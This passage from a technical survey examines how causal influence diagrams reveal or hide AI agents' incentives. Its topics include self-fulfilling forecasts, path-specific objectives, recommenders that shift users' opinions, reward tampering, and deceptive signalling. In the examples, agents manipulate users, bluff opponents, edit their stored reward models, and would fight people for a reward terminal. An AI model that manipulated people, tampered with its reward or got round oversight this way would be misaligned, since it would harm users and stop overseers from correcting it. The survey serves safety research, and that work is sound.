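The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The quadratic scoring rule gives the forecaster twice the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its stated probabilities. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.82. The forecaster gets the highest expected score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is false, but it makes a run very likely, with probability f(1) = 0.946, so its expected score is 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892.

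For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules whose best forecasts are arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecasts arbitrarily close to a fixed point. The yes/no rules reward accuracy very unevenly. A human expert, for example, could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of ⅔ but only a few cents near ½. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also found that proper rules can reward manipulation in yes/no forecasts, and offered a simple class of rules that avoids it.

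Retraining is another way to reach a fixed point. In each round, the forecaster fits its predictions to the previous round's results, treating those results as given. For the company that would have made 6, the forecasts are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on, approaching 10.5. A forecast of 10.5 is a fixed point because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the process reaches, so the forecaster doesn't choose the one with the highest score.

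The objective diagrams for one round of retraining and for the counterfactual oracle both lack an arrow from the answer to the world it is scored against, so in both the forecaster gains nothing from its influence. Yet one method ends at 10.5 and the other at 6, because the "world" node stands for different things. For retraining, it stands for the results of the last published forecast, while for the counterfactual oracle it stands for a world without a forecast.

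### Forecasts for each possible response

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses causal graphs to determine when a correct forecast exists. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing exactly when a forecast gives many Covid-19 cases a probability above ½, and distancing always prevents those cases. Then no single probability is a correct forecast, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists in every model compatible with a graph if and only if the response (here, distancing) d-separates the forecast from the outcome in that graph.

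A correct forecast can exist without the forecaster having a reason to report it. In an example with numbers from Boeken and colleagues, operation A succeeds half of the time, operation B succeeds a quarter of the time, and a surgeon picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads the surgeon to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A a 20% chance of success and B its true 25%, the surgeon chooses B and the expected error is only 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie about A, because the surgeon never performs A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

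They offer two repairs. One rewards the forecaster with whatever the decision-maker gains, plus an accuracy bonus too small to change which action is best. The other subtracts from the penalty the error that no forecaster could have avoided, which is 0.25 for A and 0.19 for B. An honest forecaster then has an expected penalty of zero whichever operation the surgeon chooses, so it gains nothing by steering the choice. The path from forecast through action and outcome to score remains, but the subtraction cancels its effect, much as compensation does in utility indifference. Whoever sets the score has to estimate the unavoidable error from repeated outcomes, at least two for each action.

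### Who chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the choice between fixed points away from the trained system. The predictor is trained on a fixed dataset and never on the consequences of its own deployed answers, so the training has the same diagram as supervised learning with independent labels. The predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention, so it can estimate what would follow from publishing any given forecast without having to find one that comes true. If several would come true, separate code picks one by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm.

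A diagram of the whole system would give this code its own decision node. The code still selects between possible futures, but designers can read the rule it uses. The path across time also remains, because the consequences of today's predictions can enter the dataset for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues respond that no training run selects a predictor for having such effects.

Heitzig proposes a rule for the choice that requires no discretion. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would each make that number true. An oracle that picks one of them sets her chance of success, but her question gives no basis for picking. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on it or on any part of it. If several sets qualify, the oracle reports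 the smallest.

If the answer has to be a single range, then under mild conditions it runs from the value with no forecast to the fixed point that retraining would reach from there. For the company that would have made 6, the range runs from 6, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast. But the rule depends on where the range starts. In Heitzig's startup example, the probability of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, and the smallest set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, so the founder would never learn that a confident forecast could also have come true. A variant that has to include every self-fulfilling number treats those numbers equally, but it reports the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which tells her very little.

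## Path-specific objectives as a general form of these proposals

A counterfactual oracle is scored in a world where nobody read its answer. A TI-unaware agent plans with a reward function unaffected by its actions, and the repaired recommender picks posts to suit opinions unaffected by those posts. In each design, the score counts most consequences of an action but leaves out those that pass through one protected variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this exclusion into a general method and redescribes six earlier proposals as versions of it.

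### States that an agent may not use as a means

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" splits the state of the world at each time step into a *robust* part, $S_t$, which the agent may use as a means to reward, and a *delicate* part, $Z_t$, which it may not. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. For example, a user's political beliefs are delicate because a recommender can exploit them and few people would want to specify which beliefs it should reward.

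A reward can be hard to write for less obvious reasons. If Z is the running reward function, a penalty for changing it may not work, because the changed function might no longer include the penalty. If Z is a share price, an agent that moves it on purpose may be breaking the law. Designers may also want an agent to keep to a role, just as judges should apply the law without weighing its political consequences. The method doesn't determine which variables are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call choosing them a complicated ethical decision.

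The formal definition uses *path-specific effects*, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. One chooses some of the arrows in a causal diagram and lets a change of action travel only along those. All other arrows carry the values they would have carried under a default action. The *path-specific objective* for an action a is the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}$$

where π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default. To evaluate an action, the agent:

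1. works out how Z would develop after the default action;
2. holds Z at those values;
3. predicts everything else as it would follow from the action under consideration, and adds up the rewards.

In the objective diagram, this deletes the arrows into later delicate states (Z) from the agent's actions and from robust states (S). Both sets have to be deleted because an action could otherwise still reach Z through S. With both sets deleted, no directed path leads from the action to Z, so by the soundness proof the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The arrows out of Z stay, which lets the agent respond to Z. The environment diagram keeps all its arrows, so the agent can still change Z by accident.

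The default matters even in a single step, as the earlier click table for neutral and provocative posts shows. If the default is the neutral post, the opinion counts as unchanged and both posts score 0.4. If the default is the provocative post, the opinion counts as shifted whatever the recommender does, so the neutral post scores 0.5 and the provocative one 0.7. In that case the recommender shows the provocative post, which shifts the opinion. The recommender has no incentive to shift the opinion under either default, and the graph is the same for both.

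### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state:

- A *policy baseline* simulates how Z would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* applies a rule for how Z usually changes, without simulating any actions.
- A *fixed-state baseline* keeps Z at its present or initial value, which works best if Z changes little.

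The substituted value must not depend on anything the action affects, or the path to Z will reappear. The loan experiment with MONA, which combines one-step rewards with overseer approval, failed in a similar way when the approval came from a frozen model that took the agent's summary as input.

At the other extreme, substituting the values that the agent's own policy produces turns a path-specific objective back into an ordinary one. MONA has a comparable scale, on which Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval by safety. The list starts with an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and ends with one who plays out the whole task in the real environment, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers can therefore claim to use either method while still giving the agent every incentive it had before.

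Choosing a baseline can also mean choosing which version of a person's preferences to score the system by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He wants to see them only if he believes them, and he becomes sceptical again whenever the system leaves him alone. Scoring the system by Bob's initial preferences looks safe if he starts out sceptical. If he already believes the theories when the system arrives, the same rule makes it optimal to keep showing them to him. A baseline that simulates leaving him alone from the first day would score the later days by his restored sceptical preferences.

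Carroll and colleagues call the first result "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of scoring an agent whose user's preferences change, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings only inaction counted as optimal. They also note that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. If so, the mathematics could not determine the right baseline, even with a more detailed graph.

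### Six earlier proposals

Farquhar and colleagues' redescription comes to this:

| Earlier proposal | Delicate state | Source of its substituted value |
|---|---|---|
| recommender with a frozen preference model | the user's preferences | fixed state |
| current-RF optimization | the reward function | fixed state |
| counterfactual reward functions and uninfluenceable learning | the reward function | policy baseline, such as a safe policy |
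| decoupled approval | the mechanism that generates reward | policy baseline, using another draw from the agent's own policy |
| context swapping (explained below) | not singled out | other copies of the environment |
| Taylor's rule for ignoring effects through one channel | whatever the channel carries | a "natural" decision, mostly in one-step problems |

The frozen recommender and the current-RF agent apply the same idea to different variables. But current-RF optimization and counterfactual reward functions lead to different behaviour, even though they differ only in their baselines. Suppose the running reward function counts rocks by mistake, and the user would correct it to count diamonds if the agent stood next to the user. Both designs delete the arrow from the agent's action to the future reward function. Current-RF optimization uses a fixed-state baseline, so the agent collects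 rocks, whereas counterfactual reward functions use the safe policy as the baseline, so the agent collects diamonds even before the user makes the correction.

A twin network does show this difference, because it includes a second copy of the world with the results of the safe policy. But it can't distinguish one safe policy from another. An agent would learn what the user wants if its safe policy is to stand beside the expert, but not if it is to stand beside the fool who approves of everything.

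The table's single row for current-RF optimization hides a remaining difference between the TI-aware and TI-unaware versions. The TI-aware agent's objective keeps the arrow from its action to the later reward function. A path-specific objective deletes that arrow, so only the TI-unaware version fits the general form.

The general form also removes the need for the three assumptions in the proof for TI-unaware agents. One of these was that nobody else can read the reward function. With a path-specific objective, an agent gains nothing by rewriting its code to please a trading partner, because the partner in the scored world sees the baseline code. The other two assumptions are unnecessary for the same reason, since the objective excludes the action's effect on the delicate state, whatever that state goes on to affect. However, the agent has to predict how the rest of the world would respond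 to a reward function that isn't actually in place.

Decoupled approval fits less well. Its baseline is the agent's current policy, but Farquhar and colleagues say that a baseline should not depend on the current policy if we want to keep the usual guarantees that learning will converge. Uesato and colleagues' proof also assumes that corruption is the same for every query, which the label "policy baseline" doesn't convey.

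Among the proposals outside the table, causal indifference fits the form if the shutdown request is the delicate state and its baseline is a random draw that gives "carry on" with probability q. The value of q then sets the threshold that determines whether the agent builds a stoppable helper. Utility indifference and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning don't fit, because neither works by deleting a path.

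### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a small task in which an agent had to reach an ice-cream cone before it melted. The agent got a reward of 1 for taking the long route and 10 for taking the short one, but a person was standing in the short route. The agent could push the person into the river, which brought no reward in itself but cleared the path.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Score with a penalty of 11 for barging |
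|---|---|---|---|
| standard | barged, then took the short way | 10 | −1 |
| path-specific | took the long way | 1 | 1 |
| path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | usually took the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent used a fixed-state baseline. While the person was on the path, it scored every plan as though they would stay there, so a plan to barge into them was scored as if the short way were still blocked. If a random action happened to knock the person into the river, the baseline became "in the river" and the agent took the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this usually desirable, because the agent adapts to changes in the delicate state without deliberately causing them.

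The paper acknowledges that including the penalty of 11 in an ordinary reward would have worked just as well here. The task shows how the calculation works, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

### Context swapping and a drifting recommender

The second experiment reused a simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. Ordinary training improved only the current prediction, so it didn't reward the network for making users more predictable. But Krueger and colleagues also trained a population of recommenders and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. This favoured recommenders whose earlier choices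 had made their users easier to predict, and users' interests changed faster and further than under ordinary training.

Their proposed remedy was *context swapping*, in which the recommenders rotate through separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it has made. They tested it first on a simpler game. At each step an agent could cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and added one point to the reward at the next step. An agent that cares only about its present reward should defect, but selection within a population often produced cooperators. With context swapping, the extra point went to a rival, and cooperation fell to near the level without selection, although it still reached 20% in some small populations.

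Context swapping didn't work in the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the copies of the environment diverge after the start, so another copy doesn't show what would have happened to the same users under a different recommender. Each recommender also returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it.

For their own test, they treated users' preferences as delicate and loyalty to the platform as robust, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy, using each baseline in turn:

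- The fixed-state baseline held preferences at their initial values.
- The policy baseline simulated the preferences that random recommendations would have produced.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed preference drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy stayed about the same, and loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Context swapping seemed to work at first because it slowed learning. But it also kept the networks from fitting one group of users too closely, which made them more accurate and eventually caused more drift.

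None of the methods stopped the drift. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing each user the same topics. The three baselines removed the extra drift that selection had encouraged, but not the drift that came from recommending accurately.

Safety therefore also requires *stability*, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. Showing that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one example. A manipulable state is by definition unstable under some behaviour, so one has to judge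 how likely that behaviour is.

They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already meet influences from many directions. Their counterexample is a user who would be radicalised by the content that interests them most. The other proposals in the table depend on the same condition, so a designer who freezes a preference model needs evidence about users as well as a diagram with a missing path.

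### Harmless influence along the same arrow

Deleting an arrow also deletes the influence designers want to keep. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives in two signalling games. In one, a defender who is strong 90% of the time either holds its position or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 to the defender, and doing what suits its strength (holding if strong, retreating if weak) is worth 1. A weak defender therefore bluffs by holding its position. When the researchers removed the path from the defender's action to the opponent's decision, the weak defender's only remaining incentive was the 1 for retreating, so it retreated.

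In the other game, the sender sees a number that the receiver has to guess, and earns points only through the receiver's guess. It usually gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten a particular wrong guess earns it more. With the path removed, the sender learned nothing because its actions no longer affected its score. The researchers' alternative, *shielding*, checked each candidate policy for deception and kept the best one that passed. It found the best honest policy in both games. Shielding needs a safe policy to start from and, in this version, a check of every possible situation. But it can separate honest messages from false ones, which removing a path cannot do because both travel along the same arrow in the graph.

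### Why experiments can't supply the missing values

A path-specific objective depends on what would happen if the agent took one action while the delicate state developed as if the agent had taken another. Over more than one time step, experiments alone usually can't determine this.

Suppose a recommender compares a new post with a default post. Each keeps half of all users on the site for the evening. Users who stay become polarised, and a user clicks tomorrow only if they both stayed and are polarised. The new post also brings 0.1 extra clicks today. Opinion is delicate, so the score for the new post combines staying as it would happen after the new post with opinion as it would develop after the default. A click tomorrow then requires a user who would have stayed after *either* post:

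| Who stays | Score of the new post | Score of the default |
|---|---|---|
| the same users after both posts | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| unrelated halves | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.5 |
| opposite halves | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.5 |

The new post is better in the first row and worse in the others. But experimenters who show each post to a million users will see half of them stay every time, because they can't show one user both posts on the same evening. The answer depends on the hidden mechanism, as it did for Ann and Bob at the party.

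"Staying" is a *recanting witness*, a variable that has to behave as though the agent took one action on one path and a different action on another. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed that experiments can determine a path-specific effect unless the graph contains a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states this condition as a rule that each arrow out of the treatment may carry only one value, but here the arrow from the post to staying has to carry two. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the first robust state after the action is a recanting witness because it affects both later rewards and later delicate states.

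Statisticians who study medical treatments have the same problem, and some replace the witness with a random draw from its distribution. In the example, this always gives the middle row. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared these substitutes with the true effects in simulations where a path could help some individuals and harm others. The substitute and true effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and disagreed about which of two paths mattered more in 15% to 56%. With a wrong sign, an agent could prefer an action that the intended objective ranks below the default.

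A simulator avoids the difficulty, because designers can rerun it with the same hidden variables and a different action. Outside simulators, Farquhar and colleagues suggest further assumptions or approximations. A poor estimate of the baseline makes the score less meaningful, but they point out that it still removes the incentive, provided the estimate doesn't depend on the action.

The agent also has to predict rewards for combinations it has never seen. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a game that chooses opponents for new players and makes money by selling them weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces, but also learns how to use one. The designers score the algorithm as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed. No real player has learned to use a mace without also coming to overrate it, so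 the data can't show whether the ranking or the skill leads to the purchase. An algorithm that attributes sales to the ranking stops choosing opponents with maces to increase sales, but one that attributes sales to skill fits the data equally well and continues to choose them.

### One diagram for learning and one for planning

In the second half of 2019, Holtman tried to draw indifference methods as causal influence diagrams and found it much harder than he expected. His early diagrams could show how an indifferent agent acted, but not the construction that made it indifferent. He solved the problem by dropping *balancing terms*, the compensating amounts in the agent's reward, and drawing two diagrams for each agent.

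The learning world, where the agent acts, includes a growing record of its observations. The planning world, where it chooses its actions, uses a model learned from that record and contains the reward nodes. Holtman argues that both are needed because indifference usually appears as a missing path in the planning world, not in the learning world, where the button or terminal does affect what happens.

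One of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can update its reward function. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a function that returns $10^{10000}$. An agent that plans with an accurate copy of its situation chooses the second, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. To fix this, Holtman changes only the planning world. He redraws the arrows that ran from future terminal signals to rewards so that they start from the present signal, and removes the links from the signals to the agent's decisions. The same changes turn a standard agent into a TI-unaware one. He adds that an earlier agent of his, which used a balancing term, behaves identically, but that its safety properties took dense mathematics to prove, while the new diagram makes them directly visible.

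The agent is indifferent only to the terminal's *signal*. The terminal's metal is part of the rest of the environment, which still has a path to reward, so the agent might take the terminal apart to make paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap metal nearby. Another problem is that in some of his simulations, people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work, much as people in Taylor's example turned to bombs when the button failed.

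In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman gives an example of what a repaired recommender loses. The recommender suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability 0.4, and if they do, they click every panda post after it. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring about 0.97. But the repaired recommender chooses posts using a planning world where opinions never change. The panda posts bring only about 0.66 clicks there, so it shows cat posts.

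Holtman's planning world does the same work as the diagram with deleted arrows in a path-specific objective. The learning world adds information that the path-specific form leaves out, as a comparison of some earlier designs shows:

| Designs to tell apart | Path-specific form | Two diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| current-RF (TI-unaware) and counterfactual reward functions | same deleted arrows, different baselines | different planning worlds |
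| counterfactual reward functions with two different safe policies | same deleted arrows, different baselines | same arrows, different functions written above the nodes |
| oracle with real erasures and oracle with imagined ones | same | different learning worlds |
| click predictor trained on clean data and on contaminated data | same | different learning worlds |
| decoupled Q-learning with and without its correction | same | same |

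Holtman's notation can therefore distinguish more proposals. The most useful example is the click predictor trained on contaminated data. In its learning world, a path runs from earlier posts through users' changed opinions to the recorded clicks, and then to the model that scores later posts. That path is absent when the data is clean. A designer who drew both worlds might notice the contamination, but a path-specific diagram wouldn't show it because it has only a node for predicted clicks.

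The path-specific form shows what proposals have in common more clearly than two diagrams do, and it allows one proof to cover every baseline that ignores the agent's action. With two diagrams, the reader has to check each planning world for paths to reward. Using two diagrams can also make designs look more different than they are. For example, Holtman's terminal agent and its predecessor with the balancing term always act the same way.

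Neither notation distinguishes the two versions of decoupled Q-learning, even though they tampered at different rates. Holtman's learning world represents the learning system as a single function from past observations to a model of the environment, and the only requirement is that the model be reasonably accurate. This suits agents that plan with an explicit model. A Q-learner has no such model, and its correction changes how much each experience affects its estimates.

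## What the diagrams leave out

Besides update rules, the notation leaves out several other things that affect proposals whose diagrams look safe. Researchers have extended it to include some of them.

### How strong an incentive is

The diagram is the same whether a recommender gains 0.001 clicks or 1,000 by shifting a user's opinion, so it doesn't show how strong the incentive is. By definition, an instrumental control incentive exists whenever two expected scores differ. An obvious measure of its strength is the size of that difference, which is the part of the score that depends on the agent's influence on the variable.

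But that number doesn't predict what it would take to change the agent's behaviour. Here is the earlier table for the neutral and provocative posts with one figure changed, the third:

| Post | User's opinion | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | original | 0.4 |
| neutral | shifted | 0.5 |
| provocative | original | 0.1 |
| provocative | shifted | 0.7 |

The recommender shows the provocative post and scores 0.7. If the user's opinion stayed the same, the score would fall to 0.1, so 0.6 of the score depends on the shift in opinion. But a penalty of just over 0.3 per provocative post would make the recommender switch to the neutral post, which scores 0.4. A designer setting a penalty needs the 0.3 figure. That figure is also easier to measure, since an experiment can show each post to a different group of users, but it includes every advantage of the provocative post, even those unrelated to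 opinion. Both figures depend on the units of reward. If each click counted for 1,000 points instead of one, both would be a thousand times larger and the recommender would behave the same, so they are meaningful only relative to the agent's other rewards.

The 0.6 combines two incompatible worlds, and Carey concludes that measuring such quantities from realistic data will require extra independence assumptions or new definitions. Sometimes the data can still narrow the range of possible values. If half of all users become polarised after seeing one post, and half of all users after seeing another, the share whom only the first post would polarise is between zero and one half. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) calculates such ranges when the causal graph is only partly known. The calculation is fast, but adding information about a mediator, a variable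 between cause and effect, can make it slow and less reliable. Opinion is a mediator here, and so is any other variable on which an agent has an instrumental control incentive, except the score itself.

Nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows it. Carey suggests that a proof might resemble the known result that statistical dependence almost always exists when a graph allows it. The recommender fits this pattern. If one draws its four click figures at random from a continuous range, the chance that two of them match exactly is zero, so it will have at least a tiny incentive on opinion. If this holds generally, nearly every system whose diagram has the path has some incentive, and only its size matters.

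*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes *incentive elasticity*, a measure of how far an agent's behaviour responds to an incentive its operator has installed. In 240 runs with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated resources by task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Those resources can include a larger model and more thinking time, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were responding to an incentive. Measuring elasticity also requires a running system, but designers often want to compare proposals before building anything.

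### Which variables get a node

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, stepping on a tile changes the reward function. If a single node represents the whole state of the grid, the path from action to reward runs through that node, so according to the diagram the agent may have an incentive to influence the state. The designers want this incentive, since moving diamonds also changes the state. Everitt and Hutter say that reward function tampering can't be defined in such a model. Someone first has to designate some tiles as the reward function and specify when changes to it are legitimate, for example on the condition that the agent doesn't walk around the user.

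Merging chance nodes cannot make a proposal look safe by removing a directed path, because any path through one of the original nodes now runs through the merged node. Merging can create false alarms. For example, if a modeller merges "later opinion" with "predicted clicks" in the repaired recommender, a path through opinion to the score reappears. Merging can also make a warning useless by attaching it to a node that everyone expects the agent to influence.

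Leaving a node out is more effective. As Holtman points out in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, one can always replace a path through a node with a single arrow and get the same predictions. If posts → opinion → clicks becomes posts → clicks, the diagram no longer has an opinion node to test. But some nodes have to stay. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues couldn't omit the human's preferences from their diagram of reward modelling, because those preferences explain why separate pieces of feedback agree.

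A modeller can also redraw the boundary of the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a Q-learner whose action leads to a new state and then to a reward. Suppose distracting a supervisor leads to a reward of 10 and honest work to a reward of 5. In the natural diagram, the path action → next state → reward allows an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But the modeller can define the agent as only the part of the program that looks up the estimated reward of each action and picks the action with the highest. This agent's utility is the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action, so no path from the action to utility runs through the next state. The program is the same and still distracts the supervisor, but the diagram no longer shows the incentive.

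Both diagrams are accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to use. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for part of the construction. Given a causal graph, it creates a value node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows to the node from that variable and its direct effects. But the algorithm starts from a list of variables, so two modellers with different lists will get different diagrams. Mechanised graphs can be used to test which variables are decisions, though Carey notes that the result still depends on how the modeller classifies the variables.

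Everitt, Kumar and colleagues argue that the modeller should choose the level of detail, because more detail makes the overall picture harder to see. A reader can test a diagram that shows no unwanted incentives by asking for more nodes. A node should be split if the designers want the agent to influence one part of it and not another. For example, splitting the shutdown request into the human's wish and the button showed why an indifferent agent might still manipulate people.

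### Systematic influence without an incentive

Suppose a recommender's frozen model of users' opinions predicts 0.5 clicks for post A and 0.4 for post B, and A happens to radicalise its readers. The recommender always shows A, so it radicalises all its users. It still has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, because its score would be 0.5 whatever happened to their opinions.

Armstrong and Gorman argue that harmful side effects can be systematic rather than a matter of chance when the protected variable shares information with something the score still counts. In their weapons game, players who overrate maces are also the ones who have learned to use them, so the algorithm associates mace skills with spending. Fixing the player's ranking of weapons may weaken that association, but there is no general reason to expect it to disappear. The algorithm can then behave as though it were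 manipulating the ranking on purpose.

More varied data might separate the two causes, but only through unusual players. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who learns to use the mace, never overrates it and buys it for its looks. An algorithm that learned from this case would choose everyone's opponents based on one artist's taste. Armstrong and Gorman point out that Armstrong's original indifference method avoids this problem by fixing the value of a random future event, which shares no information with anything in the agent's present. That works for a shutdown signal controlled by a die, but a user's opinion is not a random future event.

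A co-author of the paper they criticised replied that the concept of a control incentive covers only what an agent uses as a means to its goals, and agreed that an agent may still influence a variable without one. The paper's later version added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the agent may learn the same behaviour an incentive would have produced.

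Carey has since defined an *impact incentive* to cover these cases. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable further than a chosen threshold from where a baseline policy would have left it. If the baseline policy is to show B, and radicalisation counts as a distance of 1, the recommender has an impact incentive on opinion for any threshold below 1.

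The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is much easier to meet. The variable and some utility node must both be downstream of the decision, but they needn't be on the same path. The original recommender and the repaired one both meet this criterion, so it doesn't distinguish them. To rule out the impact incentive using the graph, a designer would have to make the recommender unable to affect opinions or unable to affect its score.

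The designers could instead penalise the impact by lowering the score by λ times the distance. A is then worth 0.5 − λ and B is still worth 0.4, so the recommender switches to B once λ exceeds 0.1. But the score now depends on opinion, which gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions near the baseline. Carey thinks this is appropriate when designers know what value the variable should have, for example when they want the recommender to counteract creators who push users towards extremism. If they only want to prevent manipulation and are happy for users to discover new interests, he recommends a path-specific objective. Neither method suits designers who want users to change their minds freely but also want to prevent systematic side effects.

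### Channels that nobody drew

An arrow marks only a possible influence, a convention that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also follows. An unnecessary arrow therefore only makes the analysis more cautious, but wrongly omitting an arrow is dangerous.

Holtman finds such an omission in Armstrong and Gorman's diagram. In it, the choice of opponent affects purchases only through the player's ranking of weapons and knowledge of the game. He suggests a third channel, in which an opponent who is sure to win steals everything the player owns, so the player has to buy replacements. A modeller could add a node for stolen possessions and hold it fixed too, then look for the next channel. Each fix makes the algorithm worse at selling things. Holtman remarks that anyone who wanted to block every channel would find it simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator.

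Whether an arrow can be left out may also depend on what the agent can do. Suppose the repaired recommender's frozen preference model is stored as a file on a server. If the recommender can only output a list of posts, the diagram needs no arrow from its output to the file. If it can also run code, it may be able to edit the file so that every post gets a perfect score. The objective hasn't changed, but the diagram now needs the path output → stored model → score.

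This is a greater problem for proposals that rely on keeping something out of the agent's reach. Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work forever, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer objectives that give the agent nothing to gain by getting past them. As in current-RF optimization, an agent that judges the edit by its present preference model will see no benefit in it. A missing arrow is therefore more dependable when it follows from the agent planning with its present model than when it depends on a barrier in the agent's surroundings.

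Carey says the graphical tests help less when people know too little to draw the graph, or when they have enough experimental data to calculate the property they care about directly. He suggests developing methods that combine partial knowledge of the graph with experiments. Even with experiments, an unknown channel is hard to handle, because testing today's agent may not reveal what a more capable one could do.

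### Structure that changes

An agent's incentives can change even when the graph doesn't. Carey's example is a lock with two dials and the combination 9-9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has an incentive to set the second to 9, but an agent that has set the first to 8 doesn't, because no setting of the second dial will open the lock. He therefore distinguishes four kinds of incentive: those that exist under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind.

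The single-decision tests still help here, because an analyst can apply them to one decision by treating all the others as chance nodes. Carey proves that if the graphical criterion then rules out an instrumental control incentive, none of the four versions can exist. The same holds for response and impact incentives. So in diagrams with several decisions, a missing path still guarantees that there is no incentive, but the presence of a path is even weaker evidence of one than it is with a single decision.

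A harder case is an agent that can create a helper agent. If the modeller foresees the helper, they can draw a node for its action and give that node an extra value, "no helper". To allow for any helper the agent might build, the modeller would need arrows from its action to almost everything, and the diagram would then rule out almost nothing.

Self-modification raises a similar problem. Everitt and Hutter handle a changing reward function by drawing a separate player for each time step. But Everitt, Kumar and colleagues say that it can be tricky to model a system that starts out pursuing goals and becomes less goal-directed through self-modification or accidental damage. Its later actions should be decision nodes if it can still plan and chance nodes if it can't, but whoever draws the diagram has to fix each node's type in advance.

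A tree avoids this because each branch has its own later events and players. Only the branch where the agent builds a helper contains the helper's choices. Trees get large quickly, though. Ten yes-or-no events need ten nodes in a causal graph but 1,024 end points in a tree. Trees also lack graphical criteria like those for CIDs, and Carey proposes developing them in future work.

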